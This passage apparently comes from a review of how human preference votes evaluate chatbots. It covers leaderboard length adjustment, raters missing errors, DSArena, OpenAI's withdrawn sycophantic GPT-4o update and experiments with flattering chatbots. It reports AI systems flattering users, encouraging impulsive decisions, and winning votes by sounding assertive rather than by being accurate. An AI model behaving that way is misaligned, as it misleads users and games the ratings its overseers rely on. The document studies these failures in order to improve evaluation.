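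A more basic problem is that the extra length can contain useful content. Suppose someone asks whether they can take two medicines together. System A gives the usual doses and warns about an interaction, while system B gives only the doses. A's answer is both longer and better because of the warning. Regression attributes part of A's win to length and deducts it. Matching is worse because it drops this pair and keeps the pairs in which A omitted the warning. The regression deduction is also the same for every system, so a system whose long answers contain useful detail loses as much as one that repeats itself.

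The adjustment can change a ranking substantially. In Chatbot Arena's 2024 adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but only because they already expected GPT-5.3 to do well.

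Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for formatting, length and language lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation with the six other capability tests. All the differences were small enough to be chance, and the comparison left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models that moved most. Still, the results don't support the idea that adjustment reveals which models are more capable.

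The unadjusted and adjusted rankings have different uses, and neither is the correct one. The unadjusted win rate better predicts what people will choose, because they will see the answers with their real length and formatting. The adjusted win rate shows how far a result depends on those features. Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both. To find out whether length or formatting causes people to vote differently, researchers have to change it while keeping the content fixed, for example by showing half the raters a plain version.

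### Do raters notice errors?

People can only reward correctness if they notice mistakes, which takes more effort than noticing a friendly tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied this with 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. One group scored the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, and another checked it for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and details that contradicted the request lowered it much less.

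In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either with authority or in a cautious, uncertain way. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate how many errors the texts contained. The paid raters missed some factual errors, and missed more in the assertive texts. The cautious texts had fewer errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the raters thought they had more. A system could therefore improve its win rate by sounding more assertive without being more accurate.

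Those models are long out of date, but HUMAINE suggests that the habit persists. An answer whose confidence better fitted the evidence had 0.91 times the odds of winning, or about a 48% chance of winning in an otherwise even pair. The effect is small, but it could matter in a close comparison between a system that admits uncertainty and one that doesn't.

Asking raters separately about accuracy helps less than one would hope. Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. Their overall impression probably influenced their ratings of details, as in Hunt's gum test. Chen and colleagues likewise found that people in the PRISM data perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.

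Persuasive arguments for false answers may have a recognisable style. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models tried to persuade people of true or false answers. The paper reports that models arguing for a false answer more often acknowledged the other person's position, while those arguing for a true one more often used mathematics and general principles. Acknowledging someone's view is pleasant and often appropriate, but a rater who rewards it will sometimes reward a falsehood.

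An accurate answer can also fail to inform its reader. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how well people understood a chatbot's response to a false statement. Models often object indirectly or mix the objection with agreement, and most forms of objection did not reliably convince readers that the statement was false. A fact-checker could pass such an answer because it contains the correction. If the aim is for users to know the truth after reading an answer, researchers have to test what those users believe.

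### Votes and correctness on DSArena

In DSArena, a more recent test, people judged work on their own data. Sun and colleagues compared the votes with nine measurable features of the two reports and of the process that produced them. The table shows how often the report with more of each feature won. It also gives the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, first controlling only for the two models' identities and then including all nine features.

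| Feature | Share of votes won | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with all nine features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer running time | 69% | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| More figures | 57% | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| More tables | 69% | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| More words | 68% | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| More pages | 50% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The report with more words won 68% of the time, but this advantage disappeared once the statistical model accounted for figures, tables and running time. The intervals for words and pages both include 1, so the estimates below 1 don't show that people disliked long reports. When people gave a reason for their vote, 61% said the report was more complete, 49% that it was more accurate and 32% that it had better charts. Counting figures doesn't distinguish useful ones from decorative ones.

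Sun and colleagues therefore looked for pairs in which the better-looking report was the less correct one. They gave 500 of the pairs to three AI judges and found 37 in which the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report between 68% and 78% of the time. The human voters chose it in only 15 of the 37 cases, or 41%.

This fits the other evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. With only 37 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 57%, so voters may have been indifferent to the conflict. The AI judges also decided which report was more correct, so they unsurprisingly tended to prefer that report. The voters knew their own data and may sometimes have been right to disagree. The 500 pairs don't look typical of the site, since voters chose the report with more figures in 70% of them, compared with 57% of all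 pairs. An independent check of the 37 pairs by a statistician would have resolved many of these doubts.

People can test whether software works. In their study of AI judges for websites and games, Chi and colleagues point out that people may prefer the look of a broken application. They therefore built separate collections of preferences and of requirements that a judge can check, such as a player being able to stand on a platform. A person checked whether each game met its requirements. An AI agent that used the games classified 82% of the requirements correctly.

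Software that works may not save programmers time. A Copilot Arena vote records which completion a programmer accepted, but a completion that looked right may need half an hour of debugging later. To show that one assistant makes programmers faster, researchers would have to randomly assign programmers to one of two assistants, give them the same tasks, and measure how long they take to produce code that passes the tests.

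In DSArena, people preferred reports that took longer to produce, but they voted after both reports were finished. Some users stopped a slow run once the other report was ready, and about 81% of those stops came within ten minutes. A system that wins votes on finished reports could lose users who won't wait for them.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model praised people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

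Several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several such signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the users' ratings probably increased flattery further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

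Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its automatic evaluations looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the update. Such trials measure users' ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they use the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' positive reaction more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

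OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's general instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

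OpenAI hasn't published the trial's figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or whether a longer trial would have revealed the problem. Users may really have liked the answers, so their reaction wasn't necessarily a measurement error. The mistake was to treat that reaction as sufficient evidence that the model was good for them.

The case also shows how training on preferences can weaken them as a test. If people slightly favor flattery, training a model on their votes can make it flatter more, and a later preference test will score it higher for doing so. Prolific adds that a leaderboard wouldn't reveal the change if every company trained this way, because win rates only compare models with each other. HUMAINE has found no sign of such a drift so far, with a correlation of about 0.01 between how recently a model joined the study and how much it flatters.

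### What flattering advice does to people

Experiments can measure these later effects by assigning people to different versions of a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used instructions to create three versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that supported the user's views, a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one that questioned the user's reasoning. In one experiment, 500 people discussed a personal problem with all three, labelled only A, B and C, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

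The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, when an even split would have given it a third. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that ran this comparison could truthfully announce that most people preferred its model, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the advice was better.

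In the longest experiment, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to one of the three versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt better after the conversations, found them more helpful and said they were more likely to act on the advice. But they became less satisfied with their real-life social contact, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent about as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot made people seem less understanding in ordinary conversations by comparison.

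The difference of 0.19 points is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow or fade. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so flattery had more chance to do harm than in ordinary chatbot use. They ran the neutral version's answers through a second step that removed any remaining affirmation, which may have made it colder than a normal chatbot and so exaggerated how much people prefer the flattering one.

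*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a related experiment in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, those who talked to the sycophantic model became less willing to consider their own part in the conflict. The comparison model was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified, but politely and with empathy. The difference between the groups could therefore come from flattery, criticism or both. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral version to separate the two effects.

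Together, these experiments are good evidence that people can prefer a chatbot, and rate it as more helpful, even when it serves them slightly worse in some respects. The experiments tested personal advice, where users often want support. Flattery probably matters less when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula and can immediately see whether it works.

### When preference is the quality in question

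For some outputs, the preferences of the people who use them are the only standard of quality. If people choosing wallpaper for their phones prefer one image generator's pictures, its pictures are better wallpaper for those people. The same is largely true of background music, jokes and the tone of a birthday message. For such outputs, a 65% win rate in a well-designed study is direct evidence of quality, even if voters judged by surface appeal, because the product is meant to please them.

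First impressions can differ from lasting ones. A catchy song may be tiring by the fifth hearing. Researchers who want to predict lasting enjoyment can give people the outputs for a week before asking them to choose.

Formatting may also be more useful than critics allow. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those studies used teaching materials, not chatbot answers, but they make it plausible that readers who prefer a well-organised answer are responding to something useful. Warmth can also be useful to someone who is frightened or grieving.

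Prolific's data also give some reason to trust voters. More effective answers won without being longer or more flattering 2.49 times as often as less effective answers won while being longer or more flattering. Even after Prolific adjusted for substance, answers were also more likely to win if they engaged with the user (odds ratio 1.23) or fitted the user's situation (1.17).

An answer counted as effective in this ratio may still be wrong, because an AI model judged effectiveness and a confident mistake can fool a model as well as a person. Prolific also reports that the share of contests decided by surface features has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, while the lead of the effective wins has shrunk from about ten percentage points to six. If the contests decided by surface features are the ones that the less effective answer won, the ratio has fallen from about 2.5 to roughly 1.7, and both kinds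 of win together account for only about a quarter of the votes. In the rest, substance and surface features presumably favoured the same answer, or the answers hardly differed. Prolific attributes the change to models becoming more alike in substance, which leaves style to decide more comparisons.

### How to narrow the gap

Expert raters can notice errors that other people miss, but they need time to check. Hosking and colleagues found that people agreed far more about whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it was factually wrong (0.64), and attributed this partly to the effort of checking. An expert with two minutes per pair may rely on the same cues as other raters.

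Raters hired by Microsoft to test MAI-Thinking-1 marked problems and looked up facts before they stated a preference. Their preferences were therefore better informed, but less like those of ordinary users, who rarely check anything. A team that wants to measure both kinds of preference can have one group vote after a normal reading and another after checking. If model A wins 60% in the first group and 45% in the second, its lead depends on readers not checking the outputs.

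Narrower questions are useful if raters have to identify something observable. Raters asked "Which answer is more accurate?" can easily repeat their overall impression. That is harder to do when they are asked to "Underline every statement that you found to be false, and give your source." Choosing raters who say they care about accuracy may not help much. In the PRISM data, people who gave a quality a high priority did not reliably reward the textual features that Chen and colleagues had designed to measure it. These people did give higher scores to models that others perceived as strong on that quality, but as the assertive texts showed, perceived accuracy can be wrong.

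The safest approach is to measure accuracy separately, with different people or an automatic test, and report it beside the win rate. Suppose raters prefer A in 60% of pairs, and checkers find a false statement in 18% of A's answers and 9% of B's. A company choosing a brainstorming tool might take A, while one answering tax questions would be wise to take B. Neither company could see this trade-off in a single combined score. The accuracy comparison also needs its own sample-size calculation, because with 100 prompts the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points.

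Harm over time is the hardest outcome to measure, because it may appear after the study has ended. Before a release, a company can at least test for the harms it suspects, as OpenAI now does for sycophancy. OpenAI has also committed to blocking a launch over worrying model behaviour even when user trials look good. A small research team can write to its raters two weeks after the study and ask whether they followed the advice, what happened, and which of the two answers they would now choose.
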